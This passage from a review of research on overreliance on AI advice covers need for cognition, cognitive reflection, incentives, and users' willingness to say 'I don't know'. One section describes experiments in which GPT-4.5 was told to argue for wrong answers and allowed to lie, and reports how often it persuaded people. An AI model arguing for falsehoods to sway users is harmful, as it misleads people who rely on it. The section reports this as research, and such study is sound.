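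The two analyses also measure slightly different things. In Study 1, people who rejected the AI's wrong answer counted as resisting it even if their own answer was wrong too. The pooled comparison counts only correct overrides, so people who are good at the puzzles will do better on it even if they reject no more advice than anyone else. But few overrides failed, which limits this advantage. If high-NFC people had overridden the AI as often as average and been right every time, their odds of following it rather than correctly overriding it would have been 73.2 / 26.8, compared with 73.2 / 19.7 for the average person, a ratio of 0.74. The actual ratio was much lower, so high-NFC people probably did reject more wrong answers.

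People choose when to ask the chatbot, which makes overrides hard to compare. If high-NFC people open the chat only when they are stuck, they will see the AI's answers mostly on puzzles where they can't check them. This would hide some of their ability to catch errors and might explain the weak result in Study 1.

High-NFC people thus seem to have consulted the AI less often and rejected more of its wrong answers. The evidence for the first finding comes mainly from Study 1, and for the second from the pooled data. Dolan's (2026) news report on the research, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, mentions only that they rejected more wrong answers.

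### Need for cognition compared with intelligence and trust

The pooled analysis also measured how much people's accuracy depended on whether the AI was right. For the average person, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Someone who never used the AI would have a ratio of 1. The table shows how the ratio changed with each trait.

| | Change per standard deviation | Ratio for a high scorer | Ratio for a low scorer |
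|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | × 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 13 | 19 |
| Fluid intelligence | × 0.69 (0.57–0.83) | 11 | 23 |
| Trust in AI | × 2.81 (2.36–3.34) | 45 | 6 |

(High and low scorers are one standard deviation above and below average. Their ratios are calculated from the average of 16.)

Shaw and Nave call this moderation, which is statistically correct because each trait changes the effect of the AI being right or wrong. These comparisons don't test whether the traits moderate the effect of an intervention, since everyone in them could use the same chatbot and no design feature was meant to reduce overreliance. The result supports the claim that NFC predicts overreliance, but it doesn't show who benefits from forcing.

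NFC was the weakest of the three predictors. On the model's log scale, trust had more than five times the effect of NFC, and fluid intelligence had twice the effect. The difference between intelligence and NFC could be chance (*z* is about 1.4), and five questionnaire items may measure NFC less accurately than a test measures intelligence. Still, a designer trying to predict which users would accept a wrong answer would learn much more from asking whether they trusted AI than from measuring their NFC.

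As in the nutrition and maze experiments, participants filled in the questionnaires after the task, which may have inflated the links with both NFC and trust. The problem is worse here because asking for help was optional. Someone who has just chosen to ask a chatbot about six of the seven puzzles may be more inclined to report trusting AI, or less inclined to report enjoying hard thinking.

### Are they just better at puzzles?

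Frederick found that people who score high on NFC also tend to do slightly better on the CRT, so they might have solved more of these puzzles without any AI. That alone could explain some of their higher accuracy when the chatbot gave wrong advice.

It is less able to explain the pooled result. Suppose that someone adopts the AI's answer on a share *a* of trials and solves a share *s* of the rest. Then

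accuracy with right advice = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − *a*) × *s*

and the difference between them is just *a*. Being better at the puzzles raises both lines equally and leaves the gap alone. The pooled analysis used odds rather than percentage points, but for people who solve around half the puzzles, the odds ratio hardly depends on *s* either. A smaller gap among high-NFC people therefore suggests that they adopted fewer of the AI's answers, and not just that they were better solvers.

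People high in need for cognition (NFC) could still have adopted fewer wrong answers because they were better at the puzzles. Someone who can solve a puzzle has less need to ask about it and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, so NFC might predict overreliance only because it correlates with skill. Fluid intelligence doesn't seem to explain the link, because the correlations among the questionnaires and the intelligence test in Study 1 were all below .2 in size. That test took only two minutes, though, and misses much of what makes someone good at trick problems. Comparing people who do equally well without AI would be a better check, but Shaw and Nave gave each participant in Studies 2 and 3 only one puzzle without the chatbot, which is too few to measure a person's skill.

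The design also provides little evidence about cognitive reflection. In their introduction, Shaw and Nave list low cognitive reflection among the traits that make people prone to surrender, but they used the CRT as the task and did not measure the trait separately. Among people with AI access, a low score could result from poor reflection or from the chatbot being wrong more often. Testing cognitive reflection as a predictor requires a CRT score from outside the task, which other experiments have collected.

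The AI's error rate is another limitation, since few people would keep using a chatbot that got half of their questions wrong. Participants who had found ChatGPT reliable in the past had little reason to expect so many errors, so following its answers may have been a sensible policy that failed because of how the study was set up. The high error rate also favored people who used the chatbot less, as high-NFC participants did. With an AI that was wrong 5 percent of the time, people who asked it more would usually score higher, and high-NFC participants would lose points by using it less.

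Shaw told Dolan that the experiments show the phenomenon cleanly but don't describe how people use AI in everyday life. He also argued that researchers should let participants decide when to consult a live chatbot rather than show them a hypothetical AI answer. The results on NFC support this, because an experiment that displayed every answer automatically would have missed the link between NFC and consulting the chatbot.

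### Pay and feedback

In Study 3, people in the treatment group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| | Control | Pay plus feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode wrong answers they had asked for | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right answers they had asked for | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle, wrong advice | 30.7% | 45.5% |
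| Solved the puzzle, right advice | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle, no AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Pay plus feedback doubled the rate at which people overrode the AI's wrong answers. People also followed more of its right answers, so they weren't simply becoming suspicious of it. This is better than the result of cognitive forcing in the nutrition experiment, where people did worse than before when the advice was right.

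Yet people in the treatment group still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They also became much better at the puzzles without AI, so wrong advice lowered their scores by 19 points, compared with 12 in the control group. Some of them may have looked up answers elsewhere once money was involved. Study 3 took place online, and the researchers could only tell people not to use other aids.

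Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Pay may have made people try harder, or feedback may have shown them that the chatbot made mistakes. Only pay would be easy to use outside a laboratory, because an interface that could immediately check users' answers would not need to give them wrong ones.

Whether low-NFC people benefited as much as others matters for inequality, but the article reports no test of this. Nave told The Capitol Forum that people might not bother with a hard multiplication unless someone offered them $100 or they really liked that kind of thing. This suggests that payment should help low-NFC people most, because the others already have a reason to think.

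The nearest evidence is indirect. Pay plus feedback seemed to help frequent and infrequent users of the chatbot about equally, but the interval for the difference in benefit was very wide (odds ratios from 0.22 to 2.19). Frequent users in Study 2 were somewhat lower in NFC. Study 2 also tested time pressure, which is more or less the opposite of a remedy, and NFC did not significantly change how it affected people's tendency to follow the AI (*p* = .58).

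Shaw and Nave could use the data from Study 3 to test directly whether the benefit varies with need for cognition. Judging by the standard error for overrides, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction if a difference of one standard deviation in need for cognition changed the benefit by about half its average size. They would probably miss a smaller interaction, even with 450 participants.

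### When people could say "I don't know"

Besides answering correctly or wrongly, people can admit that they don't know, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured it in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and told them they could decline to answer. They picked details that a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time, while people who could ask the model declined 6 percent of the time. In a repeat that used stored answers from the same model, the rates were 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it.

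The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
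| AI on request, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no money (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, money with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, money with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI made people much more willing to answer the puzzles and much less likely to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues found that confidence, where they measured it, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale among people with no money at stake.

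Even the low scores with AI may overstate how well participants reasoned. The researchers used 18 stored answers, three for each question, and at least two of them contain something that the researchers' own marking scheme accepts, namely a green turtle and a white uniform. Someone who copied every suggestion could have scored up to 11 percent, which is about what the unpaid groups with AI scored. The AI might therefore have supplied nearly all of those groups' correct answers too.

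These experiments help separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, because Marcoccia and colleagues don't describe giving any feedback after each answer. Money alone raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points among people who could use AI, whereas pay plus feedback raised it by 15 points on wrong-advice trials in Shaw and Nave's study. The tasks and payments differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that feedback may have contributed to the larger gain. Money also led people to request advice less often, on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another.

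Marcoccia and colleagues didn't measure NFC, cognitive reflection or any other trait, so their results can't show whether some people held on to "I don't know" better than others. Their last experiment would be a good setting for testing this. If high-NFC people are safer partly because they ask the AI less, they should lose that protection when the answer appears without their asking, as it now does in many search engines and writing tools.

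## Cognitive reflection scores and the use of AI advice

There is much less evidence on cognitive reflection than on NFC, because few researchers have collected both a separate CRT score and a record of what each person did with the AI. Shaw and Nave's experiments had no separate CRT score. In the NFC experiments, researchers planted wrong advice and counted who followed it, whereas studies of cognitive reflection have mostly measured related behaviour, such as which advisor people prefer or whether they use a chatbot at all.

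### Choosing an algorithm over a person

Yang and Gosline (2019), in *Cognitive style impacts preference for advice seeking from AI*, ran four studies on Mechanical Turk with 912 participants in total. Participants imagined owning an investment portfolio and chose what share of their advice should come from an algorithm rather than a human advisor. The third study added decisions about hiring, health care and college admissions. Participants also took the three-item CRT or, in the fourth study, a seven-item version.

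People who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test (CRT) wanted more of their advice from the algorithm. The correlations in the four studies range from .20 to .25. The pooled correlation is about .22, with a 95 percent interval from roughly .16 to .28, so CRT scores explain about 5 percent of the variation in preferences. Another correlation, apparently for one of the scenarios in the third study, is only .019, which suggests that this relationship doesn't hold in every situation.

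Yang and Gosline had predicted this because they thought people have an intuitive bias against machine advice and that reflection suppresses it. Or high scorers may be more comfortable with numbers, and so with algorithms.

Both explanations are consistent with the idea that reflective people overrely less. Participants in these studies saw no advice. They chose between two outside sources, not between an AI and their own judgement, and the algorithm may well have been the better source. Someone can also prefer an algorithm and still reject its mistakes. Suppose an algorithm is wrong on 10 of 100 decisions. A person who consults it on all 100 and catches seven of the errors adopts three, while a person who consults it on only half of them, sees five errors and catches one adopts four.

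Yang and Gosline suggest that organisations could get more people to seek AI advice by encouraging them to reflect before choosing an advisor. Designers of cognitive forcing hope that reflection will make people accept less of what an AI tells them. Both could happen, since people could consult AI more often but follow less of its advice. But a correlation between CRT scores and preferences doesn't show that a prompt to reflect would have either effect.

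*Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier research in which people with higher cognitive reflection scores relied less on smartphones for information.

### Students who could use a chatbot

In *Do students need to think hard?*, Moșoi, Maican and colleagues (2025) studied whether people used AI to solve problems. In May and June 2023, 487 students in Romania filled in the NFC scale, took a CRT and then worked on economics problems. One problem asked for the interest on €2,500 over three years at 10 percent a year, which is €750 if the saver withdraws it each year and €827.50 if it accumulates. Students could use a chatbot, a search engine, a spreadsheet or pen and paper, and ticked the tools they had used.

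In the paper, AI use had a correlation of .10 with cognitive reflection scores and .02 with need for cognition, so students with high cognitive reflection scores used AI slightly more, if anything. These correlations don't support the abstract's claim that students who scored high on both traits relied less on AI.

Moșoi and colleagues also found that CRT scores predicted performance less strongly among students who used AI more. Their coefficients imply roughly these numbers of correct answers out of three:

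| | Used AI on no problems | Used AI on all three |
|---|---|---|
| High CRT score | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Low CRT score | 1.0 | 1.7 |

(High and low scores are one standard deviation above and below average.)

The researchers suggest that students with high cognitive reflection scores did slightly worse with AI, perhaps because they relied on it too much. But in these figures, high scorers did equally well with and without AI, and low scorers did better with it. The chatbots may have solved mainly the problems that high scorers could solve alone. Need for cognition showed no such pattern.

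This result isn't evidence that AI narrows gaps between students, because they chose their own tools and those who chose AI may have differed in other ways. More than a third of the 791 enrolled students also did not finish. A ticked box doesn't show what the chatbot answered or whether the student accepted a wrong answer.

### Belief and acceptance

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 participants played a simulated investment game and then read fictitious predictions about their own future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. They rated the predictions on several qualities, including validity, on a seven-point scale.

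The researchers combined CRT and NFC scores into one measure of cognitive style. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it rated the AI's predictions about 0.19 points more valid, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.37. This interval nearly rules out the possibility that reflective people were noticeably more doubtful about validity. The estimated effect of cognitive style on ratings of reliability and usefulness was close to zero.

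The model also adjusts for gullibility and paranormal beliefs. If reflective people are more doubtful partly because they are less drawn to the paranormal, this adjustment could hide some of their doubt. The combined score also can't separate cognitive reflection from NFC. Still, other traits were more strongly associated with perceived validity. A one-standard-deviation increase in paranormal belief went with a rise of about 0.4 points, and the same increase in positive attitudes to AI went with a rise of about 0.35. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, too, trust in AI predicted people's behaviour better than their enjoyment of thinking did.

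Research outside AI gives some reason to expect people with high CRT scores to doubt AI advice more. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that people with higher CRT scores were less inclined to believe political statements, whether or not they were true. If they treated AI advice the same way, they would overrely on it less but also reject correct advice more often.

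Sigmund's (2025) master's thesis at Universidade Católica Portuguesa, *The Role of Decision Context and Cognitive Reflection in AI Advice Acceptance*, comes closest to testing whether CRT scores predict taking AI advice. Sigmund knew of no earlier research on the question. Participants made one choice in a financial scenario and another in a travel scenario before they saw the AI's advice. Cognitive reflection had no significant effect on whether they accepted the advice.

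However, participants mostly kept their original choices, which left little variation for any trait to predict. They had to decide before seeing the advice, so the result may not apply to people who see it immediately. Choosing between holidays is also a matter of preference with no wrong answer, so accepting advice about that choice can't count as overreliance.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, briefly describes a much larger experiment at Beijing Normal University on how sceptical 1,000 students were of ChatGPT's answers. Their general willingness to think apparently mattered more than their desire to find out whether the AI was right about a particular subject. The article doesn't name the researchers, their measure of thinking style or the size of the effect. The experiment may be relevant here, although a willingness to think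 sounds more like NFC than cognitive reflection.

The article calls this result similar to the nutrition experiment's finding that high-NFC people benefited most from cognitive forcing. But that finding was about who benefits from an intervention, and the article doesn't mention an intervention in the Beijing study.

### What does the test measure?

Even a strong link between CRT scores and resistance to wrong advice would be hard to interpret, because psychologists disagree about what the test measures. People may score low because they didn't check the first answer that came to mind or because they tried but lacked the maths, and some may score high because they had seen the problems before.

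Stupple and colleagues used response times to investigate. If people get the problems wrong because they don't stop to think, their wrong answers should be quick. The researchers timed 391 British undergraduates, none of them familiar with the test, on the bat-and-ball problem and the other two original items:

- If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? (5 minutes, but 100 is tempting.)
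- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How long does it take to cover half the lake? (47 days, but 24 is tempting.)

People who took longer tended to score higher, but the correlation was only .18, so time explained about 3 percent of the variation in scores.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer | Correct answers slower than tempting ones? |
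|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 30% | 66% | 4% | Yes |
| Widgets | 30% | 53% | 16% | No significant difference |
| Lily pads | 42% | 46% | 13% | No significant difference |

Those who gave the tempting wrong answers typically took around 19 to 25 seconds, a long time for writing down the first answer that comes to mind. On the lily pad problem, people who gave some other wrong answer were the slowest. Stupple and colleagues call such people "cognitive wastrels" rather than cognitive misers, because they seem to put in plenty of effort but misdirect it.

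Some people may also have spent the time justifying an answer they already had. Chatbot users could easily do the same, since a chatbot often gives reasons for its wrong answers. An interface that only gives them more time to think might then make them more confident in the mistake.

Response time is an imperfect measure of reflection, because someone who is good with numbers can check an answer quickly. Stupple and colleagues accept that a reluctance to think explains some of the errors, and the bat-and-ball results fit that explanation well. But they review evidence that numerical skill and working memory also predict CRT scores. Stanovich, West and Toplak had argued that the test's predictive power doesn't come from detecting gaps in knowledge, but they later accepted that numerical skill affects even the bat-and-ball problem.

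Another problem is the test's low reliability. Its three items had an alpha of only .47, and an unreliable test makes real relationships look weaker. With that reliability, a true correlation of .30 between cognitive reflection and some use of AI would appear as about .21 (.30 × √.47). Yang and Gosline may therefore have underestimated the link they found, and small studies that found no link may have missed a real one.

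### Familiar questions and a possible replacement

Researchers wrote newer versions of the CRT partly to avoid the familiarity problem, but people have now seen those too. One is the CRT2, which Lee and colleagues used. It has four items and involves less arithmetic (for example, if a farmer has 15 sheep and all but 8 die, how many are left?). Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) gave it to 473 British and American adults in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*. Depending on the item, 40 to 74 percent of them had seen it before, and the test's internal consistency was low (alpha = .24).

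Weatherhead and colleagues assembled four less familiar problems, each seen before by 5 to 32 percent of participants. The four problems had an alpha of .54. The two tests correlated at only .26, but tests this unreliable could hardly correlate above .36 even if they measured the same trait.

In the Behavioural Reflection Test, people write a few sentences about what they would do in two situations, and why, rather than solve trick problems. In one, they have paid a deposit for a birthday dinner when a friend forwards alarming customer reviews that contradict the professional critics. In the other, a popular health influencer warns against a medicine that their doctor has prescribed. An AI model, GPT-5-nano, then classified the answers using a fixed set of criteria. The task took a median of 12 minutes.

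Scores on the new trick problems predicted four of the five main outcomes. For example, each additional correct answer raised the odds of a good plan for researching the medicine by 19 percent (interval 2 to 39 percent). CRT2 scores, adjusted for familiarity, did not reliably predict any of the five. Weatherhead and colleagues think widespread exposure has weakened the older test.

However, they didn't test whether the two sets of problems differed in predictive power. The same kind of comparison made the NFC result in the nutrition experiment look stronger than it was. Adjusting CRT2 scores for familiarity also left their correlation with the new problems almost unchanged, so exposure may have changed the ranking of participants less than the researchers suppose.

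The written scenarios could still suit research on AI better than trick problems, because chatbot users often have to decide which of two conflicting sources to believe. But neither scenario includes an AI, and in both the better source is the one with professional credentials. People could do well just by trusting credentials, and Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledge that this may take little thought. The same habit might lead people to trust a chatbot that sounds like an expert.

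### Would a pause be enough?

The dispute matters to designers because a pause can prompt someone to check an answer but can't give them the skill to do it. If CRT scores mainly reflect a habit of checking, a forcing step could replace the habit, and low scorers should gain the most. If the scores mainly reflect ability, low scorers may pause and still not see what is wrong. If they mainly reflect familiarity with the problems, they are a poor guide to how anyone will respond to a pause.

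Differences in ability can widen a gap in accuracy even when a pause reduces everyone's overreliance equally. Suppose a pause makes two people each follow wrong advice 20 percentage points less often. One solves 70 percent of the problems alone and the other 30 percent. By the earlier formula, in which the gain in accuracy is *d* × *s*, the first person's accuracy rises by 14 percentage points and the second's by 6.

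Experiments by Thompson and colleagues, which Stupple and colleagues review, provide some evidence for this. Making CRT problems harder to read slowed people down but generally didn't help them find the right answers. In two experiments, only participants with higher SAT scores seemed to benefit, although other researchers have been more cautious about that result.

Ability also seems to matter for catching an AI's mistakes. University of Warwick's *Distinguishing fact from fiction* describes an assessment in which second-year economics and management students had to judge the accuracy of AI-generated answers. Only 20 percent identified the false content, and stronger students did better. Checking the AI was the assignment, so the students didn't need a separate prompt to do it.

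But motivation clearly matters too. Shaw and Nave's participants did much better on CRT problems, even without AI, when they were given pay and feedback, so many of the unpaid participants' errors were probably avoidable. Marcoccia and colleagues concluded that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to, because money had an effect in their experiments. That conclusion is a little too strong, since participants with money at stake still did much worse with the AI's advice, which was usually wrong, than without it.

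An experiment could help separate numerical skill from a habit of checking by planting different kinds of errors in an AI's advice. If CRT scores mostly reflect numerical skill, high scorers should be better at catching the AI's mistakes in arithmetic but not its mistakes about history or medicine. If they catch more of both, even compared with people of similar fluid intelligence, a habit of checking is the more likely explanation. The researchers would need unfamiliar CRT items and a separate numeracy test. They could also assign half the participants to an interface that makes them pause, to see whether low scorers then catch as many errors as high scorers.

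## Conversations with an advisor that argues for wrong answers

In most of the experiments so far, users who doubted the AI's answer could ignore it, but a chatbot can also argue back. Cameron Jones and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which reports four experiments in which an AI often tried to talk people into false answers. People higher in NFC were somewhat harder to persuade, but they may have resisted good advice as much as bad advice.

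### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). In the first two experiments, participants got 49 percent right, about the same as by guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the main measure was how often people switched.

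Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The last question was one they had been unsure about, and the advisor was right about half the time.

The third experiment had 420 participants, again psychology students, who were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. It had no half-right group. The last question was now the one that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), so every switch was overreliance. The table leaves out about half the participants, who had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer.

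| Switched to the advisor's answer on the last question | Advisor always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident, feedback | 67% | | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident, no feedback | 38% | | 48% |

Without feedback, an advisor that had argued for four wrong answers in a row was not significantly less persuasive than one that had always been right (the difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance, *p* = .35). With feedback, people became much warier of the bad advisor.

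But feedback also led people to trust the good advisor. When it finally argued for a wrong answer, they accepted that answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for people who had received no feedback. The gap is roughly three standard errors. Paying people and giving them feedback reduced overreliance in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but the chatbot there made mistakes throughout, so feedback gave people a reason to doubt it.

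### How much did need for cognition matter?

After the conversations or hints, participants in the first three experiments filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, which covers ten traits, including NFC, with three items each. The researchers pooled the three experiments, which had 671 participants in total, and left out those who had rushed through the questionnaire. They looked at the questions on which the advisor had disagreed with the person's first answer.

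People one standard deviation higher in NFC switched 3.9 percentage points less often (*p* = .005). The *p*-value implies a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 7 points. No other trait was more clearly linked with being persuaded. However, the analysis was exploratory, and correcting for the ten traits tested raises the *p*-value to .054. The evidence is stronger for changes in confidence. People one standard deviation higher in NFC moved 3.6 points less towards the advisor's answer (corrected *p* = .009).

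This effect is small. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, the same difference in NFC went with a drop of about 16 points in following wrong answers, though that figure probably overstates the gap. The short NFC scale may also understate the link.

Greater confidence or knowledge doesn't seem to explain the link. The analysis adjusts for how confident people were in their first answers. People who said they had studied physics, logic or probability did better at first on questions about those subjects, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers.

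A tendency to agree with statements is harder to rule out, because all three NFC items express a dislike of thinking. Agreement counts towards being easy to persuade on 27 of the questionnaire's 30 items, so if a habit of agreeing explained the result, nearly all ten traits should have predicted switching. Most had no clear link with it. But the total score predicted switching as well as the three NFC items did (3.9 points in both cases), which would be odd if only those three mattered. A habit of agreeing may therefore explain part of the effect.

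The order of events is a problem too, as in several earlier experiments, because participants answered the NFC items after the task.

### Resisting wrong advice or all advice

Refusing to change one's mind is a mistake when the advisor is right. The pooled analysis adjusts for whether the advisor was right, which accounts for the possibility that true claims may persuade people more, but it still estimates a single effect of NFC for true and false claims together. The researchers don't report an interaction between NFC and truth, which would be needed to test whether high-NFC people resisted false claims in particular.

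The difference matters because, with two options, a person who switches after a disagreement either corrects an error or makes one. Suppose that higher NFC reduces switching by *w* points when the advisor is wrong and by *r* points when it is right. If the advisor is wrong in a share *q* of disagreements, then

change in accuracy = *q* × *w* − (1 − *q*) × *r*

Each row below would produce an average reduction of 3.9 points if half of the disagreements involved wrong advice. (In the pooled data the share was probably nearer three fifths.)

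| | *w* | *r* | Change in accuracy, *q* = 50% | Change in accuracy, *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists only wrong advice | 7.8 | 0 | +3.9 | +0.8 |
| Resists all advice equally | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 | −3.1 |
| Resists only right advice | 0 | 7.8 | −3.9 | −7.0 |

The last column is closer to ordinary use of a good AI. If a person is right half the time, the AI is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, then the AI is wrong in only a tenth of their disagreements. A user who resisted all advice a little more would therefore be less accurate.

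Participants showed some discernment overall. On questions where the truth of the advisor's claim was unrelated to its track record, it persuaded people of right answers 81 percent of the time and wrong answers 71 percent of the time. The gap was about 17 points among people who were 90 percent sure of their first answer and close to zero among those who were 50 percent sure. It is not yet known whether the gap was also wider among high-NFC people, but the researchers' published data could be used to find out.

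### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

In another experiment, general resistance had a visible downside. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound. The AI declined to advise some of them on two of the first six decisions, which the researchers call abstention, but it advised everyone on the last two.

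Among people whose AI always gave advice, self-described financial experts accepted it on 38 percent of the last two decisions, compared with 73 percent for the others. The self-described experts' first choices were good slightly more often (65 percent, compared with 61), but their final choices were good less often (78 percent, compared with 90). Some of their refusals did no harm, because each decision had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended one when the person had already chosen the other.

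Abstention raised acceptance to 53 percent among the self-described experts and lowered it to 68 percent among the others. A direct test found that these two effects differed (*p* = .016), which is proper evidence of moderation, but by perceived expertise rather than NFC.

They also gave participants three exploratory NFC items at the end but report no results for them. The experiment could not measure overreliance because the AI never gave bad advice. But the NFC answers could show whether people who enjoy thinking reject more good advice, one of the two questions the pooled persuasion data leave open.

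### Deciding whether to delegate

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports near-null results for NFC. The 240 participants completed the six-item scale before the tasks, so the tasks could not have affected their scores. They then checked sentences for grammar errors, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures. A scripted AI was right 30 percent of the time on the grammar task, 60 percent on trip planning and 90 percent on the picture questions. On each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them, and then saw the correct answer.

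They made this choice before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment measured delegation, not whether people follow an answer they have seen. NFC did not predict delegation. The odds of delegating were 1.04 times as high for each extra point on the NFC scale, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.85 to 1.27. For someone who delegates half the time, that interval corresponds to a change of between −4 and +6 percentage points for each extra point.

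This estimate holds people's beliefs about the AI constant, so it would miss any effect NFC had by making them more sceptical. There was weak evidence of such scepticism, as each extra point of NFC went with an initial estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 2 points lower on a 100-point scale (*p* = .058). But judging by how strongly beliefs predicted delegation, a 2-point difference would change delegation by less than one percentage point. General trust in automation was more strongly related to the initial estimate, which was 7 points higher for each extra point on the five-point trust scale.

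High-NFC people may still have been better at judging when to delegate. If they delegated less on grammar, where the AI was usually wrong, and more on pictures, where it was usually right, the two differences could cancel out in the average. Biswas and colleagues don't report whether the effect of NFC varied by task. Their null result is therefore evidence against a general reluctance to delegate, but little evidence for or against selective delegation.

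### When there are arguments to weigh

A conversation gives users more to think about than a bare answer does, which could make need for cognition either more or less protective. In the third persuasion experiment, the one-line hint and the conversation both always supported a wrong answer. On the last question, the hint persuaded people 17 percent of the time and the conversation 42 percent.

Let *e* be the chance that a person thinks through the advisor's case, *g* the chance that the case convinces someone who does, and *h* the chance that someone who doesn't goes along anyway. Then

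share persuaded = *e* × *g* + (1 − *e*) × *h*

People high in need for cognition (NFC) should be more likely to examine an advisor's argument, but this helps them only if examining a wrong argument makes them less likely to accept it. Suppose people who don't examine the argument give in 60 percent of the time, and that high-NFC people examine it 80 percent of the time and low-NFC people 40 percent. If a weak argument convinces 40 percent of those who examine it, high-NFC people give in 44 percent of the time and low-NFC people 52 percent. If a strong-sounding argument convinces 80 percent of those who examine it, high-NFC people give in more often, at 76 percent compared with 68 percent. Older persuasion research raises the same concern, because strong arguments persuaded high-NFC people more than low-NFC people in the original experiment.

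The balloon question shows how this could happen. Suppose someone has guessed correctly that the balloon moves forwards when the car speeds up, and the advisor replies that inertia throws everything backwards. If they ignore the argument, they keep the right answer, but if they think about it, they may remember being pressed into their seat, find the argument convincing and switch. To see the flaw, they need to realise that the air in the car is heavier than the balloon, so it piles up at the back and pushes the balloon forwards, and a person can enjoy thinking without realising this.

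The pooled result suggests that thinking helped more than it hurt in these experiments. Jones and colleagues think that resisting a fluent, information-dense reply takes effort that low-NFC people may be less willing to make. Careful readers could also find clues that an answer was false, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, used less mathematics and fewer scientific principles when arguing for false answers. On the first four questions of the third experiment, among people who got no feedback, the advisor won 81 percent of disagreements when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. Bare hints won 25 percent when they were right and 32 percent when they were wrong.

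However, the NFC analysis seems to pool people who had conversations and people who saw only hints. It therefore can't show that the trait mattered more in conversation, and the explanation about effort remains a guess.

Conversation also lets users change the advice they get. Across the four experiments, when the AI argued for a wrong answer against someone who disagreed, it abandoned that answer in 11 percent of conversations. It did so most often on a version of the CRT's lily pad problem, where it had to claim that a sourdough starter that doubles daily and fills its jar on day 10 was half full on day 5. People who enjoy picking arguments apart might make the AI back down more often, though in about a fifth of these cases it did so in its first message, before anyone could challenge its argument.

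This protection may not last, since GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions that most often made GPT-4.5 concede, including the one about sourdough, but even on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 percent of the conversations where it argued for a wrong answer. If an advisor never concedes, a user who asks good questions still has to spot the flaw in its replies.

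## Matching the assistance to the person

In nearly all of these experiments, everyone in a group got the same interface. A system could instead give different users different designs, since a design may help some more than others. Researchers at Harvard have tried this in two ways, by measuring people's NFC in advance and by observing how often they follow wrong advice. Both methods led to better decisions for at least some users, but mostly because the system hid the AI's mistakes. There is little evidence that knowing a user's NFC helped.

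### Learning from recorded decisions

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates from past rewards which action is best in each situation. Their program learned offline, from recorded decisions, rather than by experimenting on users as it went.

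Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises. One character, Daniel, wants to become more flexible, so pilates, tai chi and yoga suit him better than running, dancing and skipping. When the AI recommended the worse set, it gave a reason that was true but irrelevant, for example that running makes the person work as hard as they can.

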